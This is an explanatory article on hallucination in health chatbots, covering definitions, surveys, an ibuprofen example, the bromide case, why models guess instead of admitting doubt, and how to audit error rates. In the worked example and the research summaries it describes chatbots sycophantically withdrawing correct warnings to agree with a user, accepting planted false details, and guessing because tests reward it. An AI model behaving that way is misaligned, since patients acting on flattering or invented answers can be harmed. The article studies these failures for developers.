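# Hallucination in public health chatbots: how developers can explain the risk to patients and the public

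## What hallucination means in a health chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is software that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. People ask chatbots what a rash might be, whether two medicines are safe to take together, or what a line in a blood test means, and they usually get a fluent reply within seconds. Some of those replies contain hallucinations, which are statements from the language model that read as fact but are false or unsupported by the evidence or by the material the user supplied.

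Researchers define hallucination in slightly different ways. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "fluent, confident AI output that is factually incorrect or fabricated". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood, and notes that a common alternative covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The alternative matters in health because a chatbot's summary of a hospital discharge letter can include a sentence that is medically sound but has no basis in the letter. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "factuality" for correctness about the world and "faithfulness" for adherence to the supplied text. A health chatbot can fail at either. The word "hallucination" is also disputed, partly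 because it already names a clinical symptom.

### Who uses these tools, and which ones

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI tools or chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. This includes 29% who asked about physical health and 16% who asked about mental health, with some asking about both. Even more people have probably seen AI-written health information, because 68% had used a search engine for the same purpose and many search engines now show an AI-written summary above the links.

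Later surveys found similar results. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. West Health (2026), working with Gallup, found a lower figure, one in four, in a survey from late 2025. These polls ask about different periods, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. KFF (2026) has figures that are comparable over time, with 29% of adults using AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. Use is still lowest among older people (17% of those aged 65 and over in the Pew survey, compared with 44% of those under 30), but NORC's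 *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest recent increases among adults aged 45 and older and first-time users.

People also use different kinds of chatbot. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer health questions among many others. Dedicated consumer products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, offer a separate space for health and wellness. Clinician tools, such as Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, are for hospitals and other organisations. DeVerna and colleagues point out that clinician tools enter a system with existing, if imperfect, licensing, malpractice liability, device regulation and institutional review, while consumer chatbots are outside that system.

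A medical label on a model is a poor guide to how well it will answer. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 5,000 items in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*. Specialist medical models tended to do better on diagnosis, while large general models often did better on decision support, summarising and the kind of conversation over several turns that a worried person at home mostly needs.

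### One question, several faulty answers

A 68-year-old woman with a sore knee might paste her medication list into a chatbot and ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a week. She takes lisinopril for blood pressure and hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic or "water tablet". A sound answer would be that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of both her medicines, that the three together can injure the kidneys, and that she should speak to a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen.

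Suppose the chatbot replies that the combination is safe if she leaves four hours between the tablets. This is an invented fact, because spacing the doses does not remove the risk to her kidneys. The claim is plausible because pharmacists do advise patients to space other pairs, such as thyroid tablets and calcium, and a model can easily apply the same kind of advice to a pair it does not fit.

Or the reply might cite a trial that found no kidney problems in patients like her, with authors, journal and year, when no such trial exists. Invented references are easy to provoke. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title that looked real but was wrong, and the years were wrong too.

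A third reply reassures her that the risk is small "since you are not taking a diuretic", but her list shows that she is. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts material in the prompt. Extrinsic hallucinations are errors about the outside world. Cossio gives the example of a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected a vaccine when the article it summarized reported the vaccine's approval. Intrinsic errors are the ones a lay user (a person without clinical training, asking for themselves or someone they care for) has some chance of catching, since she can check the reply against her own list.

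She might instead write that lisinopril thins the blood, and ask if that is why ibuprofen is a problem. Lisinopril does not thin the blood. In a faulty answer, the chatbot agrees and explains how the drug supposedly slows clotting. The advice to avoid ibuprofen is still sound, but she now has a false explanation to support her false belief, and may later stop taking lisinopril before having a tooth out because of it.

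Other bad answers contain no invention at all:

- The reply repeats a recommendation that was correct when the training text ended and that a newer guideline has replaced.
- It warns her to take ibuprofen with food to protect her stomach, which is true, and leaves out her kidneys.
- It describes ibuprofen gel, which carries much less risk because little of the drug reaches the blood, when she meant tablets.
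- It gives the right warning, she replies that she has taken ibuprofen before without trouble, and the next message withdraws the warning to agree with her. Researchers call this sycophancy.

These problems overlap. Outdated advice is false today, so a strict reader could call it a hallucination, and Cossio lists "temporal disorientation" among the types of hallucination. Sycophancy describes why a bad statement appears, and the statement may well be a hallucination too. The problems are still worth separating because they need different fixes. For example, newer sources help with outdated advice but not with a missing warning.

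If the woman with the sore knee takes the ibuprofen and her kidneys fail, the harm is the same whether the reply invented a spacing rule or left out the diuretic. A public warning that chatbots "make things up" would prepare her for the invented trial, but not for a reply that contained only true sentences and left out the diuretic.

### The bromide case

The best-known injury in this field may be of that last sort. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there, tried to escape, and was placed under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when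 many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His blood bromide was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week admission.

As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice concerned sodium. So he decided to cut out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

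Nobody can check whether the chatbot's answer was false, because the physicians had no access to the conversation and the timeline fitted either of two versions of ChatGPT. When they asked the older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide. It stated that context matters but contained no specific health warning. It also didn't ask why they wanted to know, which the physicians presumed a clinician would have done.

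If the man saw a similar reply, it would not obviously meet the definition of hallucination. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, and the case report suggests that the swap he read about was likely meant for purposes such as cleaning. The reply would then have been true, but for a different use from his. If the reply instead recommended sodium bromide as a seasoning, it was false and dangerous, and would count as a hallucination. DeVerna and colleagues write that the man was "following advice from the AI chatbot", which is a stronger claim than the case report supports. The physicians mention the general risk of scientific inaccuracies, but their phrase "decontextualized information" fits the evidence better.

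Kalai and colleagues' theory does not cover this kind of error. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. No one can judge such an answer from the prompt and response alone, because neither shows what the user meant. Anyone who counts hallucinations by checking each statement against the literature would likely find no error in a reply like the one the physicians obtained. This single case shows that an accurate sentence can lead someone to poison himself, but not how common such injuries are.

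### Why models produce false statements

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model until its probabilities match a huge collection of writing. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. After "the maximum daily dose is", the model is likely to continue with a number of milligrams, even if the right number never appeared in the training text.

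It is tempting to stop there and blame next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues think that is too quick, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their argument covers any model that learns to match the distribution of language, and it runs through a simpler task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. Writing true statements is harder than sorting, because a writer has to avoid all of the false candidates at once. They prove a bound:

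error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

Both subtracted terms are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are about right overall. A pretrained model must therefore generate errors where true and false statements look alike, even if its training text contained no errors.

Language models have the most trouble telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. They rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none. One leading model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if the date was known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a rough minimum for a pretrained model's error rate on them.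 If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

Many medical facts are like birthdays in that they can't be deduced from other facts. For example, nobody can work out the dose of a little-used drug from the doses of others. Thousands of web pages discuss ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, but an interaction involving a drug for a rare disease may appear in only one report. Models are therefore likely to make the most mistakes on questions where patients have the fewest other places to look. Errors in the training text also lead to wrong answers, as do questions phrased unlike anything in that text.

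Developers then train the model further to make it useful and accurate. This second stage, called post-training, removes many errors but doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has no chance, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

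Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the price in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point. At 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip). At 0.9 it costs 9, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would expect to lose a full point by answering and should abstain, while one with a 95% chance would expect to gain half a point.

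Ideally, a health chatbot's threshold t would depend on how much harm an error could do if the user acted on it. A question about a child's dose would get a higher threshold than a question about what "benign" means. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the product and the user. Their framework treats all errors as equal.

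Other researchers have since built the idea into training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model has to give a confidence p with each answer. One version of the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between p and that result. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) takes a more direct approach and rewards the model for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severe damage to performance, particularly in larger models. Those experiments included mathematics problems, which have one checkable answer. Questions about knee pain often don't, so the results may not carry over to health. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of Kalai,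 Nachum and colleagues' work that *Nature* published in May 2026, still reports hallucination in state-of-the-art models.

Cossio says that hallucination is inevitable, citing a mathematical proof that for any computable language model there is some set of correct answers it will fail to reproduce. Kalai and colleagues say that it is inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof Cossio cites allows only one correct output for every input and so counts an admission of ignorance as a failure, which it usually isn't for a patient. A developer can reduce hallucinations by letting the chatbot decline more questions, but it will then sometimes decline questions it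 would have answered correctly.

### What search and retrieval fix

Many chatbots now search the web or a medical library before they answer, and add the passages they find to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model no longer needs to have seen a rare fact, such as a dose, in training, and it can draw on guidance newer than its training text. Several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that retrieval reduces hallucinations.

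Retrieval leaves several problems unsolved. When a search finds nothing useful, training with ordinary scoring still favours guessing. Retrieval may not prevent arithmetic errors or contradictions of what the user said, so the woman with the sore knee could get a correct extract from the ibuprofen label next to a sentence that overlooks her diuretic. The sources can also be unreliable. DeVerna and colleagues warn that a system drawing on many pages will not necessarily prioritise the reliable ones, that models may fail to recognise an unreliable page, and that a smooth synthesis can hide disagreement among sources. Retrieval would not have helped much in the bromide case either, if the problem was that nobody asked what the chloride was for.

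### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether a wrong answer hurts someone depends on what they do with it. Trust is a user's attitude towards the system as a whole, while reliance is what the user does with a particular answer, such as accepting it or acting on it. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. The woman under-relies on the chatbot if she gets the correct warning about her kidneys, remembers that chatbots make things up, and takes the ibuprofen.

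Polls measure trust more often than reliance, and the two can differ. Gallup found that 33% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days trusted the information, and that 14% had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of it. KFF found much higher trust, 69% among those who had used AI for physical health, but part of the gap is probably because Gallup let respondents choose a neutral answer. In the same KFF poll, 58% of users later followed up with a doctor or other provider about their physical health. Low trust doesn't guarantee caution, because people who can't easily see a provider may act on an answer they doubt. About a fifth of KFF's users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

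A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, just as it should rain on 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the stage meant to make it more helpful. Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong in one of every five answers it gives at 80% confidence. That error rate may be tolerable for a question about muscle soreness, but it is not for a question about a child's dose.

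## Measuring how often a health chatbot is wrong

The usual way to measure how often a health chatbot makes mistakes is an audit. Staff collect real questions from lay users, put each one to the chatbot several times, and have clinicians grade the answers against a written standard. They record where the graders disagreed, count omissions, and separately score how much harm each fault could do. They repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

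Published studies usually do only part of this, and in different ways. The error rates they report range from under 2% to more than 80%.

### Choosing the questions

Probably the best-known result is that about half of chatbot answers to health questions are faulty. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues reported it in an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025 they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They chose these subjects because misinformation about them is common. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), they also designed the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*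 gives two examples, whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second question assumes that raw milk has health benefits.

Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if a lay user who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They also looked for false balance, where a chatbot gives unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly).

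Some questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and others were open and usually asked for a list. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open questions. Someone who asks which supplements help with tiredness is asking an open question, so an audit that used only yes-or-no questions would make the chatbot look more reliable than it is.

The subject made a large difference too. In epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), 22% of the answers about vaccines and 26% of those about cancer were problematic, which means that about two-thirds of the answers on the other three subjects were. The overall figure of one half comes from giving all five subjects equal weight. If a chatbot's users asked only about cancer and vaccines, the same answers would give a rate of about a quarter.

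The researchers also asked the chatbots for scientific references. The median reference was only 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The answers were written at a college reading level, which is harder than health agencies recommend for the public, and included few caveats. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

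The researchers accept that their adversarial questions may have overstated the problem. The result is still useful because some real users ask leading questions about raw milk, but it doesn't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. A developer has the questions its users typed, so it can estimate that rate from a random sample of them, with personal details removed.

A random sample will contain few questions on rare but dangerous subjects, such as children's doses, so the developer may want to add more of them and adjust the overall error rate afterwards. If questions about children's doses make up 2% of real questions and 20% of the audit, each of those answers should get one-tenth of its original weight in the overall rate.

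A sample of real questions also includes long, hard-to-read ones. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on 2,075 mental health questions that varied in who was asking, the topic, the situation and the tone. They compared the questions that produced hallucinations with similar ones that didn't. The questions that produced hallucinations were longer (an average of 22 words, against 17) and harder to read. The user's age, gender and other background details made no detectable difference. A developer who tests only short, easy-to-read questions will probably measure a lower error rate than the chatbot's users experience.

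### Questions that contain a mistake

Lay users often get a detail wrong, like the woman who thinks that lisinopril thins the blood. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested an extreme version of this in an August 2025 study in Communications Medicine. They wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading models (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*).

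Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports on a test of six models using 300 cases, each containing an invented detail. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it endorsed the detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A reply passed if it expressed doubt, flagged a possible error or left the detail out. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%. The worst model, a distilled (smaller) version of DeepSeek, hallucinated in more than 80% of cases, and the best, GPT-4o, in 53%.

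The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning the model that the information might be inaccurate. GPT-4o's rate fell to 23%, and the average across all six models fell by a third, from 66% to 44%, though Mount Sinai's announcement quotes a researcher saying that the line cut errors "nearly in half". Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less random, had no real effect. That makes sense if accepting the user's premise was already the model's most likely response.

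A later test shows why developers need to repeat their audits. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks*, planted an invented detail in cases for GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, far below GPT-4o's rate with the caution. A developer who assumed that the upgrade was safer, or who tested GPT-5 without the hidden instructions that its product adds to every conversation, would have misjudged the risk. The audit has to cover the product as users get it, including those instructions.

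Every test case deliberately included a false detail, so these percentages don't mean that half of all health answers are false. If one real question in 50 contained a false detail of this kind and the model accepted it 53% of the time, about 1% of answers would contain a false statement as a result.

### Repeating each question

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose an audit asks 100 questions once each and gets 10 wrong answers. The chatbot might get those ten questions wrong every time, or it might get every question wrong one time in ten. The audit can tell which is true only by asking each question repeatedly. In the first case, the developer can work on those ten questions. In the second, any question can get a wrong answer, but a user who asks again will often get a different answer and may notice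 the problem.

A test needs a wide range of questions even when developers ask each one several times. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but those answers give little evidence of how often the chatbot is wrong on other questions.

The number of answers also limits what a comparison between chatbots can show. TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* gives the problematic share in the BMJ Open audit as 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. With 50 answers each, Grok's lead over ChatGPT comes to three answers, which could easily be chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in overall quality among the five. (BMJ's announcement presents the 58% as Grok's highly problematic answers, but it appears to include the somewhat problematic ones.)

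Measuring rare, severe errors requires the largest samples. A developer who checks 300 answers and finds no dangerous ones can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. If a chatbot answers a million health questions a week, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers a week.

### Agreeing on what counts as an error

Clinicians can agree that an answer is wrong and still disagree about whether to call it a hallucination. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly suggested zoledronic acid, a drug that strengthens bone, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but it isn't a recognised one in cancer care, where doses are typically given every 3 to 12 weeks. Three of the four experts marked the answers "incorrect" and only one marked them as hallucinations. That expert's label fits if a hallucination is any false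 or unsupported statement, but not if it has to be an invented drug or reference.

Before grading starts, the written standard should specify how to grade cases like this, with examples. It should also list the guidelines graders should use and their dates, or one grader may accept advice that another marks as outdated.

Simple agreement can make graders look more consistent than they are, because most answers are fine and graders will agree on those anyway. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

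kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each flag 10% of answers. If they flagged at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, since both would pass 81% and both would flag 1%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. That is only moderate agreement, as perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

Raters can agree closely on whether an answer contains a hallucination. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* reports a kappa of 0.906 for hallucinations in 1,876 answers from seven models over four rounds. The raters resolved their 81 disagreements through discussion. The models, which are now older ones, had hallucination rates from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

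Developers should keep the original grades even if the graders later reach a consensus. They can then report two rates, one for answers that at least one grader flagged as wrong and one for answers that all of them did. A wide gap would suggest that the grading standard is vague or that doctors disagree about the medicine.

### Omissions and severity

An audit that counts only false statements can make a dangerous subject look safe. In Ni and colleagues' test, 6.5% of answers contained false or invented clinical content, while 13.2% left out something important. Of the answers to questions about crisis and suicide, only 4.3% contained a hallucination, one of the lower rates in the study, but 36.2% had an omission, by far the highest omission rate for any subject. Medication questions had the highest hallucination rate, at 10.9%.

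Ni and colleagues counted an omission when an answer left out clinically important content that anyone could reasonably expect, even if the user hadn't asked for it. An answer about self-harm that gave no crisis line would count. Three people graded every answer, and a senior team settled their disagreements. Deciding what is missing takes more judgement than spotting a false sentence, so it helps if clinicians list what a good answer must include before they see any answers. For the ibuprofen question, the list would include the risk to the kidneys.

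The severity of a chatbot's errors should be scored separately from how often they occur. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an ordinary hallucination rate counts a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol the same, although they would lead a clinician to do different things. The researchers tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics and sorted the errors into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers. In 45 of the questions, they named something that doesn't exist, so any substantive detail a model added about it was unsupported by design and graders didn't have to argue about the facts.

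A grader who scores severity separately from falsity can also flag answers that are true but dangerous, such as the reply that the physicians in the bromide case obtained, provided the grader considers that someone might eat the bromide. In the ibuprofen example, the invented trial and the invented four-hour rule are equally false, but the rule is worse because it gives the woman exact instructions for taking an unsafe combination.

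### Scoring risky language automatically

Grading by clinicians is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to automate part of it. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a risk-sensitive evaluation, which searches replies for language that could do harm if someone acted on it. The software looks for phrases in six categories:

- instructions to start, stop or change a treatment
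- statements that the user must not take or do something
- doses and schedules
- advice to seek urgent care, or not to seek care
- names of high-risk medicines such as insulin and blood thinners
- unwarranted certainty

Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. Telling someone not to see a doctor weighs more than telling them to hurry to one, for example. The score for a reply is

total weight of the phrases found ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

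The formula's denominator keeps long replies from scoring high just because they have room for more phrases. With natural logarithms, a 200-token reply scores only about 22% lower than a 50-token reply that contains the same phrases. A second measure compares the meaning of the question with that of the reply. A reply full of instructions that have little to do with the question is a particular worry.

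Doshi tried this on 200 artificial patient questions, such as "My blood pressure is 170/100. Should I take extra medication?" The test used three sizes of FLAN-T5, with a further check on Phi-3-mini, all small and old models by current standards. The largest FLAN-T5 gave treatment instructions in 31% of replies and urgency advice in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2% for the middle one. Most high-scoring replies were at least moderately relevant to the question. Scores rose substantially when the prompts invited advice on managing a condition.

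The score's weakness, which Doshi acknowledges, is that it doesn't measure whether a reply is correct. One test question describes chest tightness and shortness of breath that have lasted for hours, and the good advice to "go to the emergency room" raises the score. The correct ibuprofen answer would also score points for telling the woman what not to take. Yet a soothing reply that never mentioned her kidneys might score nothing, and so might the statement that "chloride can be replaced with bromide".

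Doshi intends the score for comparing models, and warns against using it to detect hallucinations or to decide whether a model is ready for release. The score could also help a developer choose which of several thousand replies clinicians should read first. Clinicians would still need to read a random sample of the rest, because the score can't detect omissions.

### Benchmarks and newer models

Between full audits, developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. The main one for health is OpenAI's HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it has 5,000 realistic scenarios in 49 languages and 48,000 scoring points, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions. The model GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and its grades matched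 doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades matched one another. A HealthBench score is not an error rate, because an accurate answer can lose points for being unclear or incomplete.

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. According to the abstract on Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* page, three or more physicians wrote and refined the scoring criteria for each example, and OpenAI picked examples partly because they were difficult for its current models. The standard score adjusts for length, according to the benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference, presumably because a long answer can earn points by covering everything. A low score on this test is weak evidence of how a chatbot handles a worried parent's question, since the tasks are harder and more technical.

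OpenAI reports that its models now do better than doctors on these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports its claim that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. They also found that the model less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for needed context. This is good evidence that the February 2025 figure of one half is out of date for ordinary questions. However, OpenAI commissioned these tests of its own products and reported the results itself. High ratings also don't show that lay users will make good use of the answers. An Oxford trial with 1,298 people tested that directly.

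OpenAI also runs automatic monitors on real conversations. Search Engine Journal reports that the share of health answers flagged for at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The figure is valuable because outside researchers can't measure real traffic in this way. But readers can't work out the actual rate from a 71% fall, which could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and a monitor's flag marks a possible error, not one that a clinician has confirmed.

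The newest figures need the most care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, included HealthBench results that OpenAI revised on 22 September because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. HealthBench figures quoted from the card before that date are therefore wrong. OpenAI also warns in the card that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent average use, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because the questions and grading methods change.

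Independent studies take longer and usually cover models that have since been replaced. One of the more recent, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, covers injuries to the cartilage on the little-finger side of the wrist. Graders found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers (18.2%), but no answer met their criterion for potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the faulty answers, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. However, each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and one that gets a fifth of its answers wrong would still get all 11 right about 9% of the time. All four chatbots wrote above the study's target of a sixth-grade reading level.

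OpenAI has released at least two generations of models since ChatGPT 5.5. A developer who wants a current figure therefore has to repeat its own audit after each update. Each audit should reuse some questions so that versions can be compared, and add new ones in case the old questions have entered the training data.

### Why published rates differ so much

The rates below all describe health answers or notes written by a language model, but they count different things.

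| Study | What the rate counts | Questions or task | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | False sentences | Writing clinical notes | 18 set-ups | 1.47% |
| Ni and colleagues | Answers with false or invented clinical content | Mental health questions | Llama 3.3 | 6.5% |
| BMJ Open audit, from CIDRAP | Answers that could mislead or harm | Questions designed to strain the model | Five chatbots, February 2025 | 49.6% |
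| Planted-term study, from Medical Economics | Answers that accept an invented detail | Cases with one invented detail | Six models, including GPT-4o | 66% on average |
| Omar and colleagues | Answers that accept an invented detail | Cases with one invented detail | GPT-5 | 65%, or 7.67% with a caution |

The lowest figure, 1.47%, comes from a study of 12,999 sentences cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The study counted false sentences, while the others counted whole answers. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 20-sentence answer would contain at least one false sentence about 26% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but the choice of unit alone can make a rate sound negligible or alarming. The model also had source material to work from, which made its task easier in one respect. Even so, clinicians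 judged 44% of the false sentences significant enough to affect a patient's care.

Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* leaderboard lists a similarly low "refuted rate" of 2.37 for GPT-5.2. This is probably the percentage of individual claims that a checker found to be false, so it can't be compared with the 49.6% either.

Changing the grading threshold can more than double the error rate for the same answers. The BMJ Open audit supports "half" if somewhat problematic answers count and "a fifth" if they don't. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of patients' requests for medical advice. In that study, problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, while unsafe ones ranged from 5% to 13%. The denominator matters too. The hallucination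 rate in the rosacea comparison is the share of references that the chatbot made up, which reached 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on some measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it had fewer chances to invent one.

The same model has different error rates with web search on and off. Tiller and colleagues' statement that chatbots do not use real-time data by default does not hold for products that search the web. An audit should record whether search was on, which is easy to overlook, and test both settings if users can turn it off.

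## Why lay users miss the errors

Lay users usually lack the knowledge that clinicians use to check a chatbot's answers in an audit, and the answers contain few clues that something is wrong. The chatbot probably answered most of their earlier questions well, and its interface looks the same whether they ask about muscle soreness or chest pain. This makes the risk hard to explain, because a user can fully accept that chatbots make mistakes and still not know which answers are wrong.

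### Wrong answers read like right ones

A language model's false sentences, such as the invented four-hour rule for ibuprofen, are as fluent as its true ones. They lack the warning signs a reader might notice on a bad website, like spelling mistakes or an advert for a miracle cure.

Many people look for poor quality as a sign of hallucination. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how they recognise hallucinations. Of the 68% who said they had come across them, 58% named poor content quality as the key sign. However, they could only describe the errors they had noticed. Another 14% of users weren't sure whether they had come across any, and one of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

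*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lay people can tell good medical answers from bad ones. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the researchers took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten answers from a pool of 90: 30 by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers.

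In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second, participants judged the answers without knowing the source. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three types of answer. The three types did not differ significantly in length, tone or reading ease, so participants had little besides the medical content to judge them by.

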